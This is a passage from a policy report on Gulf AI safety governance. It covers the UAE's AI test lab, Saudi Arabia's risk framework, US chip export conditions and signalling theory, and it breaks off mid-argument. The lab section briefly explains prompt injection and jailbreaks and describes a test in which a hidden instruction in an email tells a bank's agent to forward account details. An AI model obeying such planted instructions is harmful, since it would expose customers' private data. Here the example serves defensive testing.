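The Network's founding texts and later British and American announcements give no indication that the UAE or Saudi Arabia applied to join or attended as an observer, or that the members invited or refused them. According to NIST, American officials expected scientists from "non-Network governments" in San Francisco, but their fact sheet did not name those governments, so an Emirati or Saudi scientist could have attended.

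This lack of public information is hard to interpret because the Network has no application procedure, and therefore no applications to publish. A minister could have raised the subject privately and then let it drop. Claims that the two states refused to join, or that the Network excluded them, are guesses.

### The Seoul signatories by name

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names 27 countries and the EU. It is the best list for judging the two Gulf states because every country on it accepted the same text about severe risk. The table shows each country's status in the Network in July 2026.

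| Position | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Members in their own name | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 9 |
| Represented only through the EU | Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | 4 |
| Outside | Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | 14 |

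Just over half of the countries, fourteen in all, are therefore outside the network. None of them had agreed to the leaders' Statement of Intent the day before. All ten countries that did agree to it are in the network, either in their own name or through the EU.

Of the fifteen non-EU countries that joined only the ministers' statement, only Kenya has become a member of the network. The other fourteen include the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but also New Zealand, Switzerland and India, which are unlikely to be indifferent to AI safety, so absence from the network is not good evidence of indifference. The UAE and Saudi Arabia do have a stronger practical reason to join than most of the others, because they are preparing to host frontier models on a large scale.

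Members do not always take part in the network's activities. The United States did not join the 2025 test of AI agents, and the Australian Government's (2025) list of attendees at the network directors' meeting in Vancouver that July does not include Kenya. A state can remain a member while contributing very little, so if Saudi Arabia or the UAE joined, observers would need to watch what it did afterwards.

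### A Dubai proposal for a UAE institute

The idea of an Emirati safety institute has been public since July 2025, when the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, a public administration school and policy research centre in Dubai, published a brief in favour of one. According to *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025), the UAE's agreements with the United States that spring had secured it a place as a centre of AI infrastructure, but it had not yet turned its investment into leadership on AI security. The school called this a critical gap and said that the time to close it was running out.

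The case for urgency rests on the size of the investment and the number of people it could serve. MBRSG put the joint investment in AI infrastructure at $150 billion and the UAE's wider investment in new technologies at $1 trillion. It also said that data centres in Abu Dhabi could serve the nearly half of the world's population living within 2,000 miles. If that many people come to depend on computers in one country, a failure there would affect people in other countries too.

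According to the brief, the UAE's advantages are its record in cyber security, its position as a trusted partner of competing AI powers, and the size of its state investment through MGX and G42.

Experience in cyber security would help, because testing a model for hacking ability requires some of the same skills. The claim about competing powers looks weaker, since the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. Investment through G42 could hinder an institute as easily as help it. The institute's staff would have to examine a company that the national security adviser controls, and they would need some protection if they found a problem.

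MBRSG proposed that the institute focus on research into the security of advanced AI, verification mechanisms and international coordination. Verification usually means checking that somebody is keeping an agreement, for instance that imported chips are still where their owner says they are. An institute could extend the same methods to check what the chips are doing, such as whether a developer is training a very large model on them. Existing institutes mostly depend on developers for this information. Emirati inspectors could be better placed to find out for themselves because the data centres are in the UAE.

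The proposal focuses heavily on security. MBRSG wrote that the institute would fit the UAE's duty to protect American technology, and its published description of the institute's brief does not name any dangerous capabilities that the institute would test models for. The government would need to explicitly add model testing to the institute's duties for it to provide safety oversight.

The UAE could afford a safety institute. CSIS found in late 2024 that most institutes had annual budgets of around $10 million, and that the more established ones employed 20 to 30 people, mainly technical experts. Even the British institute, which had an unusually large budget, received only about £50 million a year, while the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is costing $30 billion. Hiring would be harder, because experienced evaluators are scarce and the UAE would be competing for them with AI companies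 and existing institutes.

The school has close ties to the government of Dubai, but its briefs are not federal policy, and the UAE government does not appear to have responded publicly to this one. The UAE has a domestic laboratory for testing AI, but the Network's July 2026 list, a year after the brief, included no Emirati body.

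## National risk rules and testing laboratories

The UAE has a national laboratory that tests AI systems, and Saudi Arabia has published a national method for managing AI risks. The laboratory does some of the practical work of a safety institute, though it concentrates on cyber security. Under the Saudi method, organisations assess themselves.

### The UAE's laboratory

The UAE Cyber Security Council announced the National AI Test and Validation Lab in May 2026, ten months after the Dubai school called for a safety institute. The Council governs the lab, and its main partners supply the technology. They are Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, and Open Innovation AI, a UAE company that sells software for running and testing AI systems. The lab is in Abu Dhabi, according to Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience*.

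In a joint announcement, which Open Innovation AI (2026) published, the partners listed six areas of assessment:

- how robust and safe the model is;
- whether it resists attacks such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads) and jailbreaks (wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards);
- whether it leaks private data;
- whether anyone has tampered with the model or its weights;
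- what an agent might do wrong with the tools it can use;
- whether the system complies with the UAE's rules on AI, cloud computing and cyber security.

Suppose a bank wants a certificate for an AI agent that answers customers' emails. A tester might send the agent a message with a hidden instruction to forward someone's account details, and check whether it forwards them.

The lab draws its criteria from the UAE's own policies and four outside references. ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, and OWASP, a software security group, publishes lists of common weaknesses in language models and agents. The fourth is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide. The domestic policies probably include the UAE Cyber Security Council's *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial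 Intelligence*, which is meant to protect AI systems against vulnerabilities and unauthorised access.

A system could probably meet all these criteria without anyone checking whether it could help make a biological weapon. The closest thing to such a check is a 2024 supplement to the NIST framework, which lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks of generative AI, but the partners did not mention it.

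Jailbreak testing overlaps with safety work, since a tester who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent has found a danger as well as a security flaw. But a jailbreak test measures how well the safeguards hold, while a dangerous capability evaluation measures what the model could do without them. A model with excellent filters could pass a jailbreak test no matter how capable it was in virology.

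The lab's planned scale also suggests that it will do a different kind of work from a safety institute. The partners aim to analyse tens of thousands of agents a year, and Open Innovation AI's chief executive, Abed Benaichouche, expects the number could reach hundreds of thousands. Even 50,000 a year would be about 140 a day, so software would have to do nearly all the testing. Automated testing is a sensible way to find common faults in many similar products, but a serious evaluation of one frontier model can take specialists weeks. Automated marking is also unreliable, as the network's 2025 test of agents showed.

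The partners announced neither a budget nor fees, so it is unclear who pays for the lab. The source of funding would affect how far outsiders can trust its results, because a lab that depends on fees from developers has a reason to keep them happy. Cisco and Open Innovation AI also both sell products for securing AI, and a company that fails a test run on Cisco's software might buy that software as a result.

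Testing appears to be voluntary. The partners announced no legal duty, deadline or penalty, and they described the developers who would use the lab as "seeking to demonstrate" that their products meet national requirements. However, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the head of the Council, made testing sound compulsory when he said the lab would help ensure the security of "every AI model and every AI agent deployed in our economy". The government could make testing close to compulsory without a new law by telling ministries and state-owned companies to buy only certified systems.

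A system that passes receives a national certification mark. The mark shows buyers that the system met the lab's criteria, which mostly concern security, at the time of testing. It provides little information about severe risk, and it may soon go out of date if the developer replaces the underlying model. Benaichouche acknowledged that securing AI cannot be a one-time exercise, and the lab is supposed to test continuously. The partners did not announce how long a mark lasts, what score a system needs or whether the public will learn of failures.

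In May the partners said the lab was already operational and would expand over the coming months. They did not say how many systems it had tested or certified, so it may have been doing very little then.

### Saudi Arabia's risk framework

SDAIA launched its National AI Risk Management Framework on 14 July 2026, according to Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026). The law firm Gowling WLG dates the document to April, so SDAIA may have published it three months before the launch. The framework applies to government and private organisations in the kingdom and is written for developers, operators and policymakers.

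SDAIA defines risk by how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how uncertain the model's behaviour is. It bases the framework on Islamic values such as justice and doing no harm, and draws seven principles from them: integrity and fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefits, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, and accountability and responsibility.

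An organisation sorts the risks it finds into seven categories, which Gowling WLG lists as follows:

- bias, discrimination and harm, such as hate speech;
- privacy and security;
- misinformation;
- harmful use, such as fraud, spying or cyber attacks;
- human-machine interaction, including overreliance and loss of human control;
- socioeconomic and environmental effects, such as job losses;
- safety and limitations, including a system doing things its makers did not intend.

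The Saudi newspaper Okaz printed a different list, which nearly repeats the seven principles. Gowling WLG's list is probably correct, because it has examples for each category and closely matches the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released in 2024. The MIT researchers put weapons development under misuse and dangerous capabilities under system safety. Gowling WLG mentions neither in its summary of the Saudi categories, though an organisation could fit both into them.

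Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks* lists four phases in the method: defining the context and scope, identifying and assessing risks, treating them, and monitoring. Gowling WLG counts five because it separates identifying risks from assessing them.

### A ministry's chatbot, phase by phase

A labour ministry might want a chatbot to answer foreign workers' questions about their contracts in Arabic, English and Urdu. In the first phase, officials would write down what the chatbot is for, who will use it, what data goes in and out, and when a person must step in. They might let it explain the rules but never decide a worker's complaint.

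In the second phase, the officials list what could go wrong and rate each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 4. They multiply the two ratings to get the risk's score. The table shows every possible score.

| Likelihood in a year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, under 1% (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium | 4, medium |
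| Unlikely, 1–10% (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
| Likely, 10–50% (3) | 3, medium | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
| Near-certain, 50% or more (4) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 16, catastrophic |

One risk is that the chatbot gives a worker the wrong deadline for filing a complaint, and the worker loses the claim. Over thousands of conversations, this will almost certainly happen at least once a year, so the likelihood is 4. If the officials rate the impact medium (2), the score is 8, which is high. A leak of workers' residence permit numbers might be unlikely (2) but have a high impact (3), for a score of 6, which is medium.

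The scores depend a lot on how officials describe the event. If they had asked about hundreds of workers missing a deadline instead of one worker, they might have rated the event unlikely but high-impact, and the same fault would have scored 6.

In the third phase, the ministry chooses whether to avoid each risk, reduce it, transfer part of it (for instance through a contract or insurance) or accept it. It could have staff answer all questions about deadlines, which might lower the first risk's score to 4. It could also stop the chatbot from asking for permit numbers, so that a leak becomes rare and scores 3. Each safeguard needs an owner, a timetable and a measure of success. The ministry then decides whether to approve the system, launch it with conditions, limit it or stop it.

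The fourth phase starts once the chatbot is in use. Staff might check a sample of conversations in each language every week and repeat the assessment if the error rate in Urdu passes a set level. They should also reassess the chatbot when there is a new version of the model.

In SDAIA's worked example, a government agency uses a language model to draft internal reports, with a person checking everything and no sensitive data. According to Gowling WLG, SDAIA identifies eight risks in this example and rates them all medium. The medium rating covers seven of the sixteen squares in the table, so the method may not help managers much in deciding which problem to fix first.

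A more serious weakness for frontier AI is that a catastrophe with a yearly chance just under 1% scores 4, the same as a trivial fault that is almost certain to happen. Only a catastrophe with at least an even chance of happening each year reaches the top level. Nuclear regulators commonly want the yearly chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000, but the Saudi scale would still rate that chance as "rare" if it were nearly a hundred times higher. An organisation can also accept a risk within limits it has agreed, so a developer could follow the whole procedure and release a model with a small but real chance of contributing to mass deaths.

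### Whether the Saudi rules bind anyone

The framework is not binding by itself. The law firm Gowling WLG describes it as a governance tool that sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. Another law firm, CMS, writes in *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* that SDAIA's guidance is generally non-binding unless it is tied to an enforceable law such as the data protection law. The International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT*, an American trade note on an earlier draft, described "compliance requirements" for developers, so either SDAIA softened the text or the note overstated it.

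SDAIA has relied on persuasion so far. It introduced the framework to more than 150 specialists from 45 public and private bodies at a Riyadh forum, according to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Gowling WLG expects the framework to influence later decisions on enforcement and liability. A court deciding whether a company had been careless might well consider whether the company had followed the framework.

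A separate Saudi draft, the Responsible AI Policy, would go much further. SDAIA consulted on it from 3 April to 3 May 2026. The policy would sort AI systems into four risk tiers, ban the release of critical-risk systems, and hold back high-risk systems until SDAIA had accredited their safety reports and technical test results, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026). SDAIA could also suspend systems in the top two tiers. Large companies and organisations in high-risk sectors would have to comply first.

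Companies would also have to register some applications and have their high-risk systems audited, according to Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026). The consultancy cautioned that the draft was not an AI law, and it is unclear how SDAIA would enforce it or whether it has adopted a final version. SDAIA would need people who can judge the test results companies submit. Hiring them would give the kingdom something close to the staff of a safety institute.

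Saudi Arabia's cyber security regulator, the National Cybersecurity Authority, took comments until 5 August on its *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026). The guidelines address the security of AI systems themselves and cover governance, defence, resilience and outside suppliers. They are closer to the Emirati lab's work than to SDAIA's framework.

### A frontier model trained in the Gulf

An American developer could rent chips in Abu Dhabi or near Riyadh, spend three months training a frontier model there, then copy the finished weights to servers in other countries and sell access to customers there. Nobody in the Gulf would use the model, which might turn out to be able to guide an amateur through culturing a dangerous virus.

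The Emirati lab would probably never test this model. Al Kuwaiti spoke of systems deployed in the UAE's economy, and the lab expects to serve developers based in the UAE. An American company selling elsewhere has little reason to apply. If it did, the published test areas would not require the lab to check whether the model helps with biological weapons, and the only sanction the lab has announced is withholding a mark that would matter little to customers abroad. G42's own safety framework would at least cover a model that the company trained itself.

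The Saudi framework is wider because it covers private organisations in the kingdom and is meant for those that train models as well as those that use them. It would cover the data centre's operator and any Saudi subsidiary of the developer. But they would assess the model themselves, using whatever tests they liked, and could judge the danger to be rare, which would make it a medium risk. SDAIA could not use the framework to stop the training or the release.

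Saudi Arabia's draft Responsible AI Policy might give SDAIA the power to demand test results for a model trained in the country and sold only abroad, and to suspend the model. The policy would apply to anyone who develops AI applications or solutions in Saudi Arabia, and training a model there arguably counts. The developer could reply that its engineers did the work in California, or that a model alone is not an application. SDAIA would have to overcome these objections, classify the model as high or critical risk, and decide that selling access in another country counts as a release.

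Another Saudi draft, the Global AI Hub Law, could have the opposite effect. The government consulted on it in 2025, and it would let foreign entities host data in the kingdom under their own law. Two of its three kinds of hub would need a formal agreement between states, while a "virtual" hub would have a more flexible approval process, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). CMS notes that the draft does not regulate AI models and had not become law. But a model's weights are data, so a developer that kept them in such a hub might argue that Saudi rules did not apply to them.

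Either government could still stop a training run by ordering the operator to switch off the machines. That would be useful only if officials knew there was a reason to do it, but an operator can see how much power a customer uses without learning what the model can do. The order would also have to come early, because the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up one or two terabytes, which a fast connection can send abroad in under an hour.

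Emirati and Saudi officials could fairly answer that few governments would do better. The United States has no federal law requiring developers to test frontier models before release, and Britain's institute relies on voluntary agreements. The main exception is the European Union, whose AI Act by default applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If the first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus ran about 100,000 recent Nvidia chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the chips would perform that many operations in a little over a day.

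Developers of such models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the serious risks they find, and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control among the risks to assess. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and require its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market.

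The EU's AI Act would therefore cover the imagined model if the developer sold it in Europe, wherever it was trained. But a developer that trained a model at the Emirati-backed campus planned in France and sold it only in Asia would probably escape the Act's duties, because they depend mainly on where a company offers its model. If Europe hosted the training, its law would leave nearly the same gap as the Gulf states' laws do.

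The comparison makes the lack of a Gulf law easier to excuse, but it does less to excuse the lack of people who can test models, since Britain has them without such a law. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are also competing to attract the training runs that rules can miss if they apply only when a model enters a market. The two governments could require developers to give notice before any run above a certain size and to hand over the results of dangerous capability tests before the weights leave the country. The Emirati lab already has the equipment to start checking such results, but it would need to hire specialists in biology and other dangerous fields.

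## Technology-security agreements with the United States

The conditions on American chips supplied to companies in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh come from US export licences and from agreements that the UAE and Saudi Arabia made with Washington in May and November 2025. A company that breaks these conditions can lose its supply. Neither government has accepted a comparable penalty over the safety of an AI model. The UAE has since signed three broader documents under Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, but they are no more binding than the summit declarations.

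### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 to bring together countries it trusts along the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It aims to compete with China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads the initiative.

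The UAE took part in the launch of Pax Silica but did not sign the founding declaration that day, according to Heidlage and Kolluru's note to their consultancy's clients, *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*. It joined in January 2026, according to the Emirati news site 24's *الإمارات تعزز حضورها في تحالفات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). By the end of the June summit in Washington, Pax Silica had 24 members, including the EU and Qatar but not Saudi Arabia.

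In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members say they will work together on screening investments, building infrastructure and reducing "excessive dependencies". They will also "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, which is probably the main attraction for Abu Dhabi. In return, they "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their own rules against undue access to sensitive technology. The declaration lists frontier models among the technologies members might develop together, but it includes no agreement on testing those models.

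Critics have doubted how much the initiative does in practice. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean wrote that its members had yet to announce clear partnerships between governments and companies. Bean wanted to see investments or American budget commitments by its first anniversary.

It is unclear why Saudi Arabia has stayed out. The kingdom signed its own AI agreement with the United States a month before the launch, so it may see little need for a second route to American chips. It may also want to keep its options open with China. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 on a draft American letter warning countries that had signed Pax Silica texts that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. If Washington enforces this, Saudi Arabia will still be able to join China's framework, but the UAE will not.

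### The June statement on AI opportunity

At the June summit, 35 countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity. They included the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, which was not a member of Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Saudi Arabia did not sign.

The signatories listed "Pro-innovation Regulation" as a shared priority and supported policies that advance technology and investment, according to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) described this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

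The statement would give an Emirati official only a weak argument against requiring developers to test their models, because Germany, Italy and the Netherlands also signed it while the EU's AI Act applied to them. The UAE signed the June statement in Washington, but that does not explain why it did not sign the Paris Call on AI safety in November, because six of the nine governments that signed the Paris Call had already signed the June statement.

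According to Brussels Report (2026), Helberg has also presented Pax Silica as an alternative to UN initiatives that stress "digital sovereignty", which he thinks leads countries to duplicate each other's investments. The UAE evidently sees no need to choose between the two, since Al Olama attended the UN's dialogue in Geneva less than two weeks after the summit and asked that access to infrastructure be a priority.

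### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a Pax Silica meeting: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow within about a week, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. He did not mention Saudi Arabia.

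The ten countries agreed to protect sensitive technology from illicit transfer and unauthorised access. Their broad definition includes software, components, materials and know-how whose improper transfer could pose economic, military or intelligence risks, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). A frontier model's weights would almost certainly qualify. The signatories took on no treaty obligations, and any specific measures depend on later decisions.

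They also planned five working groups, covering innovation policy, adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The last could discuss how to protect model weights from theft, but none is responsible for evaluating what a model can do.

Six days earlier, a group of governments had signed the Paris Call, which includes common evaluations of frontier models. Britain and Japan signed both texts, Bahrain signed only the Paris one, and the UAE signed only the American one. The UAE's choice may have depended as much on the host as on the subject, since it relies on the United States for chips and does not rely on France for anything comparable.

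### The two agreements of 2025

The United States and the UAE announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, along with the 5 GW campus, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership with the United States during the crown prince's visit to Washington that November. Neither agreement's full terms appear to be public, though press statements were more detailed for the UAE agreement.

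| Safeguard | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion of technology | Guarantees against it, and closer alignment with US national security rules | General commitment to protect American technology from foreign influence |
| Use of the computers | At the campus, US cloud companies and other approved providers | No public list of eligible users |
| Operation | American companies are to run the campus's data centres | Humain, with American partners at some sites |
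| Security and reporting | Conditions of G42's licence | Conditions of Humain's licence |
| Tracking and inspection | No detailed terms known | No detailed terms known |

Export licences are the firmest part of these agreements. Since late 2023, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips to either country. In November 2025 the department authorised the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements, which it did not publish.

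The department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the licences. It can revoke them, put a company on a list that cuts it off from American technology, and impose fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. At around $30,000 a chip, 35,000 chips would cost about $1 billion, so the largest fine could be about $2 billion if officials treated the whole order as one transaction. Deliberate violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

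These penalties fall on companies and individuals. The Emirati and Saudi governments have made political promises to Washington, and it is not known what penalty either would face for breaking one. In practice, the United States could slow or stop the next delivery of chips. Nvidia releases better chips about once a year, so a country whose deliveries are delayed or stopped falls behind quickly.

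Microsoft and G42 signed an older private contract with a clearer remedy, an assurance agreement, when Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024. They had worked out the agreement with both governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that Microsoft could seek financial penalties against G42 through arbitration in London, without relying on the Emirati courts.

### Which safeguards would also serve AI safety

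Controlling who uses the chips could do the most for AI safety. Before renting out computers, a cloud company can check a customer's identity, ownership and plans. A small group that wanted to build a weapon would have trouble passing these checks. The company could also ask any customer how large a training run it plans.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models capable of assisting cyber attacks. Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal a year later, before the rule had taken effect.

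Customer checks would reveal less at the Abu Dhabi campus, where the main users are well-known companies like OpenAI. It would be more useful to know what OpenAI's newest model can do, which identity checks do not cover.

One way to check a chip's location is for a server to send it a signal that only that chip can answer and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 km away. A chip moved from Abu Dhabi to Shanghai, more than 6,000 km away, would take at least 60 milliseconds to reply. Nvidia said in late 2025 that it had built optional software for checking location, but it is not known whether G42 or Humain must use any such tool.

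Pax Silica has its own tracking project, but it covers only goods in transit and would not show how their owners used them after delivery. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system that would verify cargo cryptographically, starting in Panama, and may later extend it to other countries.

Tracking chips has some value for safety because the number of chips limits how large a model their owner can train. If 35,000 chips each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in ninety days. That is 27 times the amount of training computation at which the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models begin by default. An official with only a delivery record could therefore work out that G42 or Humain was able to train such a model, but not whether it had, because the chips might have been used to answer customers' questions instead.

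Inspecting hardware also doesn't test the models that run on it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in May 2025 that diversion would be easy to detect because server racks are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an inspector could just count them. He was probably right about large installations. But the American bureau had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad in 2024, including one in the UAE, and they check that goods are where the licence says they should be. Testing a model would require different skills and access to the model, which belongs to the customer.

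The security requirements help more directly, because guards, access logs and well-protected networks make a model's weights harder to steal. This reduces a severe risk, even if the people who demanded the requirements were thinking about Chinese spies. The requirements don't reduce the risk of an owner releasing a model without enough testing.

Rules against reselling to China or using Chinese equipment do the least for safety. G42 could follow them and still train and sell a model that explains how to culture a virus, which no publicly known condition in either agreement prohibits.

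### Groundwork for oversight, or oversight from Washington

These arrangements could plausibly make safety oversight easier to establish. G42 and Humain have to keep records of their chips, secure their buildings and report to a regulator that can punish them, and an authority checking on dangerous training runs would need much the same. The Dubai school that proposed an Emirati safety institute similarly argued that the institute would fit the country's duty to protect American technology.

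The US government can also use security powers to restrict access to the models themselves. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said officials had warned that the wrong people might get hold of them. At the Pax Silica summit that month, The National reported, Helberg said his government had been careful about releasing its most advanced models so that friendly countries would not suffer attacks. He described threats to critical infrastructure and cyber security, which overlap with the severe risks the ministers listed at Seoul but are narrower.

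The same episode is the best evidence for the opposing view, that the agreements leave control with Washington and American companies. Emirati and Saudi users were foreign nationals too, and Pax Silica membership did not exempt the Emiratis. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) treated it as a sign that access to powerful models was becoming a governance decision. In this case the American government made the decision and an American company carried it out.

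The flow of information is just as one-sided. American law generally keeps companies' export licence submissions confidential, so if a report from an Abu Dhabi data centre revealed something alarming, Emirati officials might learn of it only from the company or the Commerce Department. The department's other aims include promoting American chip sales and keeping partners away from Chinese chips, so it might hesitate to punish a large customer over a safety problem that involved neither theft nor China.

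The public evidence favours the sceptics. The United States designed the safeguards around its own concerns, and neither Gulf government has said that it uses the resulting information to examine models. Either could start doing so without US permission. G42 and Humain already have to prepare reports for the United States, so the UAE Cyber Security Council and SDAIA could ask for copies and add a question about the largest training run at each site.

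## What these choices show about intent

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia seems to have explained publicly why it is outside the Network of safety institutes, so observers have to infer from their actions whether they mean to build safety oversight. That is hard because a government that worries about dangerous AI would do many of the same things as one that only wants to look responsible. Scholars of diplomacy have studied a similar problem for decades, mostly in the context of treaties and threats of war.

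### Cheap talk and costly signals

A signal is an act that shows others something about the sender that they cannot observe directly, such as how firmly a state would defend an ally. Cheap talk is a signal that requires no sacrifice from the sender, whether or not the sender means it. A costly signal is one that a state without the stated intent would find too burdensome to imitate. Animals send costly signals too. In the book chapter *Cheap Talk*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms gives the example of an antelope whose high leap shows that it is fast enough to escape, because a lame antelope could not make the same leap.

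*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) described two ways leaders can make their signals costly. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, for instance because voters would punish them. Or they can sink costs by spending something at the outset that they will not get back, as when they mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he acknowledged that the reasoning does not hold in every real case.

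Fearon had audiences at home in mind when he wrote about tying hands. Voters cannot remove the governments in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh over a broken promise about AI, so the people who could punish a broken promise are mostly foreigners, such as American officials and investors.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs must be paid in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base. Reducible costs are paid at once, but the sender can recover them by keeping the promise. When Quek tested all four kinds in experiments, only reducible costs were more persuasive than words alone when the costs were low. On this evidence, neither a nominee's time nor the €20,000 a year that Saudi Arabia pays to belong to the Global Partnership on AI should add credibility.

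Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has applied the four kinds of cost to AI. It classifies a public commitment to test models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. By that classification, G42's safety framework ties the company's hands and the Emirati laboratory is a sunk cost.

An expensive commitment shows a particular intent only if the expense would deter a state without that intent. A government that wanted prestige would also pay for a UNESCO centre like ICAIRE, so the centre is good evidence that Saudi Arabia wants to be known for AI ethics but poor evidence that it wants to test models. Similarly, a company that wanted American chips would accept the reporting conditions in G42's and Humain's licences whatever its owners thought about AI safety.

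In Martin's (2010) model in *International Institutions*, a reliable state gains from cooperating, while an unreliable one gains from joining an organisation and then breaking its word. Suppose membership is worth 10 to the reliable state and 4 to the unreliable one. If the burden of joining is 12, neither joins. If it is 7, only the reliable state joins. If it is 2, both join, and existing members learn little from a state's decision to join.

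Joining the Network would cost a Gulf government a few salaries and some travel, so a state that joined would have proved very little.

### Lessons from treaties

Governments obey most treaties even though nobody punishes violations. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) suggested that this is because governments mostly choose treaties that require little of them, and compared them to a school orchestra that avoids embarrassment by playing easy pieces. If so, a high rate of compliance doesn't show how much governments are cooperating.

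A treaty can be measured by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In one example of two countries that cut tariffs, the threat of only two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%.

This finding applies well to how governments choose which AI texts to endorse. The New Delhi declaration, which required nothing on severe risk, has far more endorsers than the Paris Call, though the Paris Call is only a few weeks old and may gain more.

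The finding applies poorly to the wording of the texts. A government that expects punishment for breaking a rule will refuse a demanding one, but nobody punishes a government for neglecting a declaration. Ministers can therefore accept ambitious language freely, as they did at Seoul, where they planned risk thresholds that they never agreed on. Ambitious wording in a non-binding text is weak evidence that the signatories accept demanding duties.

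Some governments also ratify treaties without carrying them out. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied government repression from 1976 to 1999 and found that governments often ratified human rights treaties as "window dressing". Some became more repressive afterwards, because ratification made them look legitimate and relieved the pressure on them. Guatemala had ratified all six of the most important treaties by 1992, but abuses there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. The study also found that campaigners used the legitimacy of human rights to press governments, and practices improved.

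Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, is more optimistic about ratification itself. She found that it improved practices on average and that cynical ratification was not typical.

Governments can use AI declarations as window dressing even more easily than human rights treaties, because the declarations lack even the weak monitoring that those treaties have. It is also harder to show that a government has failed to carry out a declaration. For example, it is unclear exactly what Saudi Arabia would have to do, or fail to do, to breach the Bletchley Declaration.

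The hopeful findings apply less well to the Gulf, because Simmons stresses the people inside a country who have a stake in their rights, and campaigners can do little where the state does not tolerate them. Foreign organisations can do some of what local campaigners would do. For example, METR's count of companies with safety frameworks makes it easy to notice that the Technology Innovation Institute is missing.

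### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A state that means to oversee advanced AI wants a public body able to test it.
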